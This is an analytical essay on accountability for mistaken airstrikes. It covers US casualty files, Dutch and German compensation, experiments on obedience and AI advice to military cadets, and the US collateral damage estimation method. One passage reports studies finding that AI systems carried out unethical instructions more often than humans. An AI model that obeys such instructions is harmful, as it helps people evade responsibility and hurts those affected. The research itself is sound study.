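| Kabul, 2021 | 10 | No charges | None | Payments offered to relatives |

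### The casualty files

These four strikes are not a representative sample. They became famous because a court, a charity or a newspaper kept asking about them, so accountability for them was probably better than average.

After requests and lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act, the *New York Times* received 1,311 of at least 2,866 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. In 216 of the 1,311, the military had judged the report "credible", meaning that the strike more likely than not caused civilian casualties.

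None of the records showed a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action, according to Khan. One mentioned a "possible violation" of the rules of engagement. Staff recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12% of the credible cases, or at most 25.

The purpose of the assessments is to decide whether civilians were harmed, so any punishment might be recorded in a later file. The *Times* also had fewer than half of the records, and those weren't a random sample. Even if the 216 credible cases were a random sample, finding no discipline in any of them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one case in seventy. The files therefore can't prove that nobody was ever punished, but they make it hard to believe that punishment was common.

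The military's reply was that an honest mistake, made on the best available information, is not in itself grounds for discipline.

### Was the system simply excusing honest mistakes?

That reply has a serious argument behind it, since the law permits some attacks that kill civilians and an honest error is seldom a war crime. *Civilian Casualties, Drones, Airstrikes and the Perils of Policy*, in War on the Rocks, argues that if the law banned every attack certain to kill civilians, fighters would surround themselves with civilians to become immune from attack. On this view, a low rate of punishment might mean only that most strikes were lawful.

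That may well be true of many strikes, but someone has to check whether a mistake was honest, and the files suggest that the checking was poor. Across all 1,311 assessments, investigators visited the site of a strike only once and interviewed witnesses or survivors only twice. The military fairly pointed out that investigators may be unable to reach a site in hostile territory. But the command that had approved a strike was often also responsible for examining it.

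Military reviews could badly undercount civilian deaths. In July 2016, American special operations forces bombed what they took to be three Islamic State staging areas in the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar. The military carried out a full investigation, concluded that between 7 and 24 civilians might have died among the fighters, and found no negligence. When Khan's team visited, it documented more than 120 dead villagers, who had been sheltering in houses. In another case, analysts dismissed a report of deaths in Mosul after watching 82 seconds of video. More than three years later, the Pentagon acknowledged that 16 civilians had died.

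A warning from inside the military did not guarantee an investigation. A 2019 strike in Syria killed about 70 people, most of them women and children, according to the military's first assessment. An Air Force lawyer flagged it as a possible war crime, which should have triggered an investigation, but none followed at the time, according to Ramming Chappell (2024), and coalition forces bulldozed the site. The Pentagon ordered a high-level review only after the *New York Times* exposed the strike in 2021, and that review found no violation of the law of war.

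Hathaway and Khan (2024) review the same military assessments from a legal perspective in *"Mistakes" in War*. They argue that some of the events the military calls mistakes are criminally culpable, and that states as well as individuals have a duty to prevent certain mistakes. Hardly any of these cases reached a court, so their argument is about what courts could find.

The honest-mistake defence is therefore much stronger in some cases than in others. It holds up reasonably well for Klein, whose beliefs German prosecutors tested against recordings and witnesses, although the parliamentary commission still thought he should not have given the order. For most of the 216 credible cases, nobody outside the military had investigated thoroughly enough to know whether the defence holds.

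### Money without liability

Payments to civilians have been more common than convictions, but the governments that paid usually denied that they owed anything. A family that has lost its home may care more about money than about punishment.

Germany paid $5,000 for each of 91 people killed by the tanker strike and each of 11 injured, $510,000 in all. The payments were *ex gratia*, meaning that Germany made them voluntarily, without accepting that it owed them. They covered roughly twice as many victims as the prosecutor had estimated, which was about fifty killed or injured. This was generous, and it meant that Germany could pay without first establishing who had died.

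American payments were much rarer, with fewer than a dozen recorded in the casualty files. The military authorised none for Tokhar, where the parents of an eight-year-old boy had to scrape together $6,000 for surgery on his arm.

The Dutch have argued about compensation for years. After a vote in parliament, the government agreed to spend about €4 million on the Hawija region, but it refuses to pay individual victims. On his visit in January 2026, Brekelmans said that Dutch law did not allow individual payments to everyone affected, according to Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike*. In June his successor, Dilan Yeşilgöz, told parliament that payments could set a precedent and would be hard to make without arbitrariness, according to Metro's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026). She added that the practical problems had never been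 the main argument. That argument seems to be that the bomb factory was a legitimate target, the reason the Netherlands Ministry of Defence gives for denying liability.

Individual payments are possible, because the Netherlands has made them. In 2022 the district court in The Hague ordered the state to compensate victims of a 2007 bombing of an Afghan housing compound at Chora (Rechtbank Den Haag, 2022). The state had argued that the Taliban were using the compound for military purposes, but the court found that it had not shown this. In March 2026 the ministry admitted that a Dutch strike at Mosul University ten years earlier had killed seven civilians, and offered payments to their next of kin. Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* credits Dutch journalists with prompting that investigation.

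The Dutch parliament asked the government to look into limited payments for well-documented victims of the Hawija strike, but the government declined in July 2026. A lawsuit by victims and relatives was still pending that month, and the Netherlands Ministry of Defence (2026) accepted in an internal note that a ruling might lead to individual damages.

A government can pay for a machine's mistake as easily as for a colonel's, and it can refuse just as easily.

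### Who lost their jobs, and what changed

Three men in Berlin lost their jobs after the tanker strike, over what they had told parliament or kept from their superiors. Franz Josef Jung, defence minister at the time of the strike, resigned from his new post as labour minister after it emerged that he had misinformed parliament about civilian deaths. His successor as defence minister dismissed the head of the armed forces and a senior official, according to The Local (2012). Klein, who had ordered the strike, was chosen for promotion to general in 2012, which the army called "wholly normal" and overdue, according to DW's *Promoted after inquiry* (2012).

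Hennis, the Dutch minister, resigned in 2017 over a mortar shell accident in Mali that killed two Dutch soldiers. The findings about what she had told parliament on Hawija came more than seven years later.

Voters and parliaments can punish a minister for concealing a strike whether or not software helped to choose the target. Getting an explanation for the strike depends more on having a human decision-maker. Klein could say what he had seen and whom he had asked, and investigators could compare his account with the tapes.

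Explaining a mistake can also help prevent the next one, if people act on the explanation. In March 2025, almost ten years after the Hawija strike, the Dutch cabinet accepted all of the Sorgdrager commission's recommendations, including changes to how it handles allied intelligence, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike*. American commanders had learned little from their own assessments, only about a quarter of which included any further review, recommendations or lessons.

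In August 2022, after embarrassing press coverage, the Pentagon adopted the biggest American reform, the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) cites the plan alongside the *New York Times* investigations. The plan provided for specialist staff and a new centre to study how strikes harm civilians and how to prevent that harm. In 2025, under a new administration, the Pentagon moved to close the offices that did this work.

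## Do people feel less responsible in a chain of command, or beside a machine?

Part of the case for human-led targeting depends on people feeling responsible for strikes. An analyst who feels responsible for a strike has a reason to check the photographs again, even without fearing a court martial. That reason is weaker if she sees the strike as the staff's or the general's responsibility, and fear is unlikely to make up the difference because armies have punished so few people for mistaken strikes. Psychologists have tried to measure this feeling of responsibility in people who give orders, people who obey them and, more recently, cadets who take advice from a machine.

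### Diffusion, displacement and many hands

*Diffusion of responsibility* happens when people feel less responsible for something because many others contribute to it too. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated it in a classic 1968 experiment on failure to act. Students overheard, through an intercom, what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

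In *displacement*, a person shifts responsibility for an act onto one other person, usually the superior who ordered it. Only two people need to be involved. A soldier can be certain that his shot killed a man and still believe his officer is responsible for the death.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson's phrase *the problem of many hands* describes cases where so many people contributed to an act that an outside investigator cannot tell whose contribution made the difference. This can happen even if everyone involved feels fully responsible.

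The strike on the cold store could involve all of these, even if people did all the work. The analyst has doubts about the trucks but nominates the building anyway because a board and a lawyer will review it. The lawyer reads the file closely but takes its facts as given, since establishing facts is the intelligence staff's job. Each of them checks a little less because other people are checking too, which is diffusion. The commander is also inclined to check less, because a dozen people have passed the file before it reaches him. Their agreement looks like strong evidence, even if they all relied on the same analyst.

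The launch crew has much less to think about. It has coordinates and an order that looks lawful, and if its members feel uneasy, they can displace responsibility by telling themselves that the commander made the decision.

When the investigator arrives, each person in the chain can defend what they did. The analyst wrote "probable weapons store", the lawyer advised that a weapons store was a lawful target, the commander approved the strike on that advice, and the crew hit the right building. If any one of them had stopped, fourteen people would have lived. A fuller record of the board's meeting would help the investigator, but it would not necessarily have changed how responsible the analyst felt when she nominated the building.

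### What happens to people who obey

The most famous evidence on displacement of responsibility comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. He told volunteers they were helping with a study of learning. Whenever a stranger in the next room gave a wrong answer, an experimenter told the volunteer to give him an electric shock, 15 volts stronger each time, up to 450 volts. The stranger was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. Milgram reported that 65% of his volunteers went on to levels described to them as dangerous (cited in Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020, *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*).

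In a less famous version, which is closer to the work of a targeting staff, the volunteer only read out the questions and somebody else pressed the switch. 37 of the 40 volunteers stayed to the end.

Milgram's experiments have well-known weaknesses. Some volunteers said afterwards that they had suspected the shocks weren't real. The experiments also show only what people did under orders, so we can't tell whether they felt less responsible or felt terrible and did it anyway.

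Emilie Caspar, a neuroscientist now at Ghent University, has studied that second question for about a decade in experiments with real electric shocks. She asks participants how responsible they felt, but because people know what they are supposed to say, she also uses an indirect measure.

In the indirect measure, a participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay in milliseconds. People judge the delay to be shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when, for example, a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger move. Psychologists call this *intentional binding* and use it to gauge the *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the author of an action and its effects. A longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency. Hardly anyone would think of faking the answer, but the differences are only a few dozen milliseconds, and some psychologists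 think the effect has more to do with noticing cause and effect than with authorship.

In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) put 36 young women into groups of three who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The researchers first set the current for each woman at a level she found painful. In one condition, the agent chose on each of 60 trials whether to shock the victim, and earned five cents for each shock, while the commander watched. In the other, the commander chose and told the agent what to do, and both earned the five cents. A tone followed the agent's key press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds.

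| Role | Who chose | How responsible they said they felt | Average estimate of the delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | The agent | 89% | 437 ms |
| Agent | The commander | 41% | 487 ms |
| Commander | The commander | 81.5% | 477 ms |
| Commander, watching | The agent | Not reported | 475 ms |

The women's answers suggest that whoever made the choice felt most of the responsibility. Agents under orders disclaimed about half of it, and commanders claimed nearly as much as agents who chose freely. An army could accept that, since at least one person feels responsible for each act.

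The time estimates are less reassuring, because commanders gave almost the same estimates when they had ordered the shock as when they had watched someone else choose. Caspar and her colleagues had called the hope that agency passes up to the commander "socially optimistic", and these results went against it. Neither the person who decided nor the person who pressed the key showed the sense of agency of someone who did both. The researchers suspect that commanders reported feeling responsible because they knew they should. In an exploratory analysis, the gap between acting and commanding was wider among women who scored higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits.

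The result may instead reflect the method, as the researchers themselves note, because the commanders only spoke and the method was developed for people who move a finger. An earlier leader-and-follower experiment, *Action and perception in social contexts*, also found no binding between leaders and the effects of their followers' actions, possibly because those effects came too long after the leader's own key press. In a second experiment with 33 women, Caspar and colleagues gave the commanders a key of their own. Agents again rated their responsibility low when they had to obey, at 37%, compared with 83% when they were free to choose.

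The finding about subordinates is solid for volunteers like these, but the finding about commanders depends on a measure that may not suit them. The volunteers were students or people of that age, causing someone mild pain for small sums of money. They also knew that they would soon take the victim's place, whereas targeting staff don't expect to change places with the people a strike might hurt.

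### Does military training help?

The 2020 study by Caspar and colleagues repeated the shock experiment with people from the armed forces. The first part compared 38 junior officer cadets with 39 civilian students. As usual, the civilians had a weaker sense of agency under orders than when they chose freely. The junior cadets showed no difference, because their sense of agency was lower than the civilians' even when they chose freely. It made no difference whether a ranked officer or a civilian gave the orders.

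The second part compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. Privates resembled the junior cadets. The senior cadets, like civilians, had a clear sense of agency when they were free to choose and a weaker one under orders. Their brains also responded more strongly than the other groups' to the tone that followed an order. The researchers take this to mean that the senior cadets were paying more attention to the consequences.

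Caspar and her colleagues suggest that officer training, which stresses personal accountability, restores the sense of agency that people lose as subordinates. They did not follow the same people over time, so it might instead be that cadets with a strong sense of agency are more likely to stay. When they checked, however, the junior cadets who later left had a stronger sense of agency than those who stayed.

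If these findings are right, the people who approve strikes may feel more strongly that their decisions are their own than the people lower down who assemble the evidence. A private who chooses freely may also not feel very different from one who obeys, which complicates the usual picture of human-led targeting.

Most people on a staff pass things on rather than originate orders or carry them out. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which people who relayed an order to hurt someone were more obedient than those who had to do the hurting. The new study compared participants who chose whether to order a shock with participants who only relayed the experimenter's choice. In brain scans, regions associated with empathy responded equally to the victim's pain in both roles, and more weakly than in people who had delivered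 the shock themselves. The people who had delivered shocks came from an earlier study, and only 23 of the 40 participants in the new one gave usable scans.

They also had a simple robot press the final button in place of a person. This made no difference to the commanders' sense of agency. One brain response to the victim's shocks was stronger when the robot pressed the button, perhaps because the commander had no other human to share the act with. On this evidence, replacing the launch crew with a machine would not make the commander feel less involved. But the robot only carried out orders, which is very different from suggesting a target.

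### Taking advice from a program

A group at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, working with Caspar, has tested machines that do make suggestions. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) reports its first experiment, a pilot in which thirty-one cadets played drone operators. They watched a radar grid that showed friendly troops and sometimes an enemy. If they left the enemy alone, it killed five friendly troops. If they attacked, they might kill up to thirty, with a probability that depended on distance. The researchers called these friendly deaths "collateral damage", although the task included no civilians.

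Cadets did the task with a basic distance marker, then with an added risk gauge, or with a program that recommended attacking or holding fire. After each block they rated their responsibility for their decisions from −100 to 100. The average rating was 84 with the marker alone, 72 with the gauge and 59 with the recommendation.

The cadets felt less responsible even with the gauge, which made no recommendation. It only multiplied the number of troops by the probability of hitting them, the sort of fixed calculation that staffs have used for decades. The further drop from gauge to recommendation was not statistically significant. If that result held up in real headquarters, part of the loss of responsibility that people fear from AI would have started with the first program for estimating blast damage.

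The intentional binding measure did not change with the level of support. This was surprising because an earlier flight-simulator study by Bruno Berberian and colleagues had found that people's sense of agency weakened as automation increased.

The group's next study, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), again had cadets decide whether to attack, this time with no AI, with an AI that leaned towards attacking or with one that leaned towards restraint. Both AIs influenced their decisions in the hard cases, and cadets reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one. Their implicit sense of agency rose with morally difficult decisions, not with AI advice as such.

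Two years earlier, in 2023, the pilot had found the reverse, a weaker implicit sense of agency in the morally difficult trials. The tasks were similar but not identical, so both results could be right. Still, because the same laboratory got opposite results with this measure, it is weak evidence in an argument about war.

Some of this may reflect a real effect. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* describes two experiments in which people worked beside an animated character. When the character was able to act, people reported less control, but intentional binding, the implicit measure, went up. When the character only watched, neither measure differed from when people worked alone. The researchers propose that the brain tracks its own actions more closely when something else might have caused the result. If so, intentional binding would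 reflect how the brain tracks who did what, which is related to feeling responsible but distinct from it.

The self-reports are more consistent. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, gave 36 cadets and officers scenarios that included civilians and infrastructure, with either 15 or 4 seconds to decide. On the same scale from −100 to 100, average responsibility was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it. It was 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with 4. The two effects can be compared because the same people used the same scale throughout. Having an AI adviser lowered felt responsibility about two and a half times as much as being rushed did. Neither effect was large, and even with the AI, the average rating was about 85% of the way up the scale.

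A related preprint, *Split-Second Decisions*, describes a very similar task, so it may not be independent evidence. Its AI sometimes gave obviously wrong advice. Participants felt less responsible with the AI, especially when they had little time, but they seem to have taken back some of the responsibility when the advice was bad. The difficult scenarios were hard by professional standards too. According to the preprint's supplement, serving officers who judged them beforehand chose to attack only 20% of the time.

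That adjustment is encouraging, but it requires the person to notice the error. If a program labels a shelter as a weapons store because the heat and traffic resemble those of one, the analyst has no obvious error to react to.

### Is a machine worse than a superior?

The studies differ too much to show that human hierarchy weakens people's sense of responsibility far more than AI does, even though the cadets' ratings fell by only six points on a 200-point scale and those of Caspar's volunteers fell from 89% to 41%. Caspar's volunteers had to obey, whereas the cadets could ignore the program. The volunteers also hurt a real person and then gave one overall rating, while the cadets in the time-pressure study attacked pictures and rated each decision after seeing how it turned out.

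A fair test would give the same cadets the same advice, sometimes from an officer and sometimes from a program, and ask how responsible they felt each time. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar study, in which 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a human adviser or a humanoid robot. The human and the robot influenced the cadets' ethical decisions about equally, but this result doesn't show how responsible the cadets felt for those decisions.

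Being under orders seems to greatly reduce how responsible people say they feel. Advice from a machine seems to reduce it too, though by less in absolute terms in the studies so far, and nobody has ruled out that equivalent advice from a colleague would do the same.

Machines might also differ from colleagues in that people can seek one out when they want to be relieved of a decision. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants divided money between themselves and someone else and could involve an AI in the transfer. Those who did gave away significantly less, and people who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility were more likely to involve it. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) ran two experiments with 5,639 participants. People rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, which looks a lot like self-justification.

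A human subordinate provides some check because he can refuse an order. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people. Participants behaved less honestly when they delegated a task to AI, and AI systems carried out unethical instructions more often than human agents did. All of this evidence concerns money and cheating. An officer choosing a target also has lawyers, rules and enemies to consider, so results from five-euro transfers are weak evidence about airstrikes.

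### Does feeling less responsible lead to worse decisions?

Most writers who cite these experiments assume that it does. The experiments themselves give surprisingly little support for that.

In Caspar's first experiment, women ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave as free agents, 31.6 against 29.2 out of 60. In the second, they ordered fewer, 31.3 against 36.3. Differences in the sense of agency did not predict who gave more shocks. In the Belgian pilot, cadets felt 25 points less responsible at the highest level of support than at the lowest, but they attacked about as often. They chose the option with the lowest expected losses 94% of the time with the basic marker and 96% with the recommendation, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

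The recommendation in the pilot study was always the option with the lowest expected losses (apart from one tie), so following it could hardly hurt. Following an adviser that is sometimes wrong could do harm, and how often people follow one is a separate question from how they feel about it. Perhaps felt responsibility matters most for actions that the button-pressing tasks didn't allow, such as an analyst staying an extra hour to ask about the trucks.

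Feeling responsible for a strike matters for accountability even if it doesn't change any decision, because someone who regards the strike as her own is more likely to report that something went wrong. Ten years after the Hawija bombing, the Dutch defence ministry was still asking why the detachment commander had not reported probable civilian deaths.

### The nearest human gets the blame

How responsible people feel can be quite different from how much others blame them after a failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for cases in which a complex automated system fails and people blame a human who had only limited control over it. The human absorbs the blame and protects the system and its builder's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

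One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused crew stalled an aircraft that could still fly. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors. Elish thinks these accounts gave too little weight to a design that had left the crew with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in an emergency.

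A death in Arizona in 2018 fits the idea even better. An Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never identified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking at her phone, so she was partly responsible. But Uber had given her the tedious job of watching a car that rarely required her to intervene, which predictably led to inattention.

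The analyst at the cold store is in a similar position. Her name is in the log because she "confirmed" the target, but the log doesn't include the people who gave her three minutes to do it.

It is unclear whether observers tend to blame the nearest human. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imagined crashes in which a driver and an automated car shared control, and found that when both made a mistake, people blamed the driver more. Other experiments have found harsher judgments of machines than of people, and *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* concludes that research has not reached a consistent answer. The results probably depend on the scenario people are given.

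In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017) asked respondents to judge a decision in a military story. A human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone had to choose whether to fire a missile at a terrorist compound, risking a child's life, or cancel the strike. Respondents blamed humans and machines differently, which the researchers attribute to a belief that humans belong to a social structure in a way that machines don't. People accept a pilot's superiors and orders as part of the justification for firing. So the chain of command may make a soldier's act seem less his own to observers, as it does to him.

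The closest case to decision support is a person taking advice and then deciding. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra let evaluators spend money to punish people who had behaved selfishly after advice from an AI, advice from a human or no advice. Evaluators punished selfish behaviour less after selfish advice than after no advice, whether the advice came from an AI or a human. However, they held people more responsible for following an AI than for following a human. If these results carry over to the military, a commander who said that the computer had recommended the strike could expect some leniency, about as much as one who had followed a bad human adviser.

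Elish assumes that somebody will get the blame, but armies have usually concluded that nobody should, so the idea needs adjusting for war. If people risk penalties mainly for breaking rules, as the Kunduz hospital and Kabul strikes suggest, an analyst who follows the approved procedure, including the flag, will probably face none. She is at greater risk of becoming the crumple zone if the case turns into a scandal and the force needs someone to blame.

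### One name on the order

Military lawyers have a good answer to much of this. An armed force assigns the decision to one commander, in writing, before the strike, so responsibility does not depend on what people feel. However many people worked on the file, the investigator knows whom to question first.

The experiments give this answer some support. Caspar's commanders at least said they were responsible, and her senior cadets, who were trained to hold such posts, had a stronger sense of agency than privates did when free to choose. Colonel Klein never claimed that someone else had ordered the strike on the tankers. The same arrangement works when software has ranked the targets, because a person still signs for the strike.

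The weakness of a signature is that it identifies who decided but not who caused the mistake. If the commander honestly believed a bad file, he can answer every question and the investigator will still have to trace the error through the staff or the software. Naming him solves the many-hands problem for the decision to strike but leaves it largely unsolved for the facts behind it. *AI and the future of IR* argues that both individuals and formal organisations can bear duties, but today's machines can't. On that view, an army could itself be at fault for running a process in which nobody had the job of asking who was sleeping in the cold store.

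Naming one person as responsible for a strike can also encourage displacement of responsibility. The clearer it is that the commander answers for the strike, the easier it is for the analyst to treat her doubts as his responsibility. A force could counter this by naming the analyst as responsible for the identification, the lawyer for the advice and the commander for the decision. But then the commander has more people to blame, and if a program made the identification, the analyst would be answering for a judgment she had only agreed with.

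## What does the label "collateral damage" do to responsibility?

After the strike on the cold store, a coalition spokesman would probably describe the fourteen deaths as "collateral damage". The phrase can be used without mentioning who caused the deaths, and critics think armies like it for that reason. It may still seem fair, because nobody on the staff meant to kill the families.

### A term from nuclear planning

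The earliest known use of the phrase in this sense is in a 1961 article by the economist Thomas Schelling about the harm that nuclear attacks on military bases would do to people living nearby. American officers used it in Vietnam. Television audiences learned it from briefings during the 1991 Gulf War and NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo. After the Kosovo campaign, a panel of German linguists chose *Kollateralschaden* as the worst word of the year. Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, used the phrase for the nineteen children he had killed.

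The US military defines collateral damage as unintentional or incidental harm to people or property that would not be lawful targets. This definition covers two very different events. In one, a commander bombs a real weapons store, knowing that the blast will probably kill the family next door. In the other, he bombs a shelter that he mistakes for a weapons store. He killed the people in the shelter because he was wrong about who they were, so the usual moral defence of collateral damage applies only to the family, whose deaths he accepted in order to destroy the store.

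### Double effect

That defence is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm one foresees but does not intend, even when causing the same harm on purpose would be wrong. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas used similar reasoning to argue that a man may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life. Later Catholic theologians set out four conditions: the act must be permissible in itself, the person must intend only its good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be important enough to justify the bad.

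Philosophers usually illustrate the doctrine with two bomber pilots. One kills children to break the enemy's morale. The other destroys an arms factory, knowing the blast will kill the same number of children in the school next door. If the children survived, the first pilot's plan would fail, but the second pilot would be relieved. Many people feel this difference matters morally, and the law of war draws a similar line between deliberate attacks on civilians and incidental harm.

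The obvious objection is that both pilots knew the children would die. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that a pilot's intention matters for judging his character, but usually doesn't settle whether he may drop the bomb. Elizabeth Anscombe, who accepted the doctrine, complained in 1961 that people abused it by treating intention as a little speech to make to themselves before doing what they liked. Michael Walzer tried to repair the doctrine in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that a soldier must not only avoid intending to kill civilians but also try to reduce the number he kills, accepting some risk to himself if necessary.

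Walzer's version is useful in practice because an outsider can check it. A court can't easily establish what a commander intended, but it can find out whether he chose a smaller bomb or waited until the street was empty. American staff record many such choices when they estimate civilian harm.

### How American analysts produce the estimate

The fullest public account of their method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction the Pentagon has since replaced with a classified edition. An analyst works through up to five levels. At each of the first four, she draws a danger area around the target, using a radius that comes from a table of weapon effects and includes an allowance for the weapon missing. If the area contains no civilian buildings or gathering places, the estimate is "low" and she can normally stop. Otherwise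 it is "high" and she goes on to the next level, which places tighter restrictions on the weapon.

At level 1, she confirms that other staff have positively identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow the attack. She then draws one circle large enough for almost any conventional American weapon. She may ignore a building inside it only if it is clearly uninhabitable, such as an animal pen or a house without a roof. If her images are more than 90 days old, she must tell the commander about the added risk. She also checks for chemical plants, dams and anything else that could spread the harm.

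Level 2 assumes a guided weapon, which gives a smaller radius. At level 3, the analyst uses the radius for a particular warhead and fuze. Through level 3, the edge of the danger area is where a standing person has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. The tables assume this person wears a summer-weight uniform on open, rolling ground.

Level 4 usually requires a fuze that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground or inside the target, so earth or walls absorb the fragments. The analyst now considers how strong the neighbouring buildings are. The limit is 1% structural damage from blast, because the Joint Chiefs assume that people indoors are hurt mainly when a building collapses on them.

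She reaches level 5 if civilians are still at risk, or if the target itself has both military and civilian uses. Here, she estimates the number of casualties. For each affected building, the formula is:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people comes from a regional table that lists typical densities for homes, schools, shops and so on, by day, by night and during special events. Good current intelligence about a building can replace the table's figure. The casualty factor is 1 for people outdoors and for buildings in the inner half of the danger radius, and 0.25 for buildings that only the outer half reaches.

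Suppose the cold store stands near a two-storey house and a row of small homes. With invented densities of 4 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 1.5 by day, the worksheet would look like this:

| Building | Affected area | Casualty factor | Night | Day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House | 2,000 sq ft | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Row of homes | 1,500 sq ft | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Total, rounded up | | | 10 | 4 |

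The analyst compares these totals with the casualty cut-off value in the rules of engagement. An earlier edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), called this value the commander's "primary decision aid". With a cut-off of 10, the cold store counts as low at any hour, since only a higher number exceeds the cut-off. With a cut-off of 5, the analyst would write "Day attack only". If every version of the attack exceeds the cut-off, the decision goes to the defense secretary or the president, unless they have delegated it.

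The cut-off settles who may approve the strike. It doesn't settle whether the strike is proportionate.

### What the estimate leaves out

None of the fourteen people sleeping in the cold store appears in the table above. The analyst counts the people inside a target only if she knows that it also has a civilian use or that the enemy is using people there as human shields. Her colleagues had classed the cold store as a weapons store, so she counts only people outside it, starting with the neighbours.

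This gap is serious because an estimate can be calculated correctly and still leave out everyone who dies. The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted in 2009 that most collateral damage incidents resulted from misidentifying the target, and the 2015 edition repeats the point in a footnote.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the estimate also excludes weapons that malfunction, and passing cars and pedestrians whose presence nobody could predict. Analysts don't have to produce an estimate for guns up to 105 mm fired from aircraft, including the kind carried by the gunship that hit the Kunduz hospital two months before the 2015 edition came out. In urgent cases, an aircrew or a forward observer can make a rougher estimate and report it verbally. A casualty worksheet also leaves out families who lose their homes and patients who die later because a strike cut the hospital's electricity.

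The 2015 list of exclusions also includes secondary explosions, such as those that did much of the damage at Hawija. The 2009 list doesn't include them. The Joint Chiefs issued another edition in 2012, so the addition may not have been a response to Hawija.

They also warn against presenting the result as a precise "casualty count". That is good advice, but it is hard to follow when the last entry on the form is a whole number and the next step is to compare it with another whole number.

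### How do the estimates compare with the deaths?

In 2011, the law professor Gregory McNeal published figures he had obtained from the US military, showing that fewer than 1% of the pre-planned strikes that followed the method had caused any collateral damage. Misidentification caused 70% of these cases, and weapon malfunctions caused 22%. A commander had knowingly accepted the harm for the military advantage in only 8%.

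If those figures are right, the doctrine of double effect covers about one in twelve of the harmful strikes, and the rest were errors or malfunctions. To defend an error, a commander has to show that he took reasonable care. He can't argue that the deaths were foreseen but unintended, because he didn't foresee them.

The 1% figure is harder to believe, because it depends on the military noticing the deaths. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of 103 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq and reported in 2017 that about one in five had killed civilians, 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Their sample came from one area during one campaign, and McNeal's figures cover earlier wars and only pre-planned strikes. But even a large difference between the wars probably wouldn't explain a gap that size. The coalition seldom sent anyone to look, so it had little chance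 of finding out how wrong its estimates were.

The Pentagon says its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of past strikes, according to Defense Daily. It does not appear to have published a list of strikes with the estimate beside the number of people who died, which outsiders would need to check this. Such a list could help commanders as well as civilians. Another Defense Daily article quotes an argument that recalibrating the model would correct systematic underestimates and also give commanders more freedom where the model overestimates the danger.

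### Eight hundred deaths that nobody decided on

Now suppose that the estimates are right on average, and that the coalition's cut-off for higher approval is 10 expected civilian deaths. (The American method also counts the injured, but counting only deaths keeps the example simple.) Over six months, commanders approve 200 strikes, each expected to kill four civilians. None needs higher approval, and a lawyer reviews each one and finds the harm proportionate. The expected total is 800 civilian deaths.

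Each commander decided on four deaths at a time, so no one decided that 800 deaths were acceptable. Under the cut-off, commanders could have approved attacks with up to 2,000 expected deaths in total without referring any attack to higher headquarters. The law does not require anyone to add up the deaths, because the proportionality test applies to each attack separately.

The total is also easier to predict than the result of any single strike. A strike with an estimate of four deaths might hit an empty house or kill a family of nine. If the errors in these estimates are independent, they largely cancel out over 200 such strikes, and the total will be fairly close to 800. So the deaths are most foreseeable as a total, which nobody is making a decision about.

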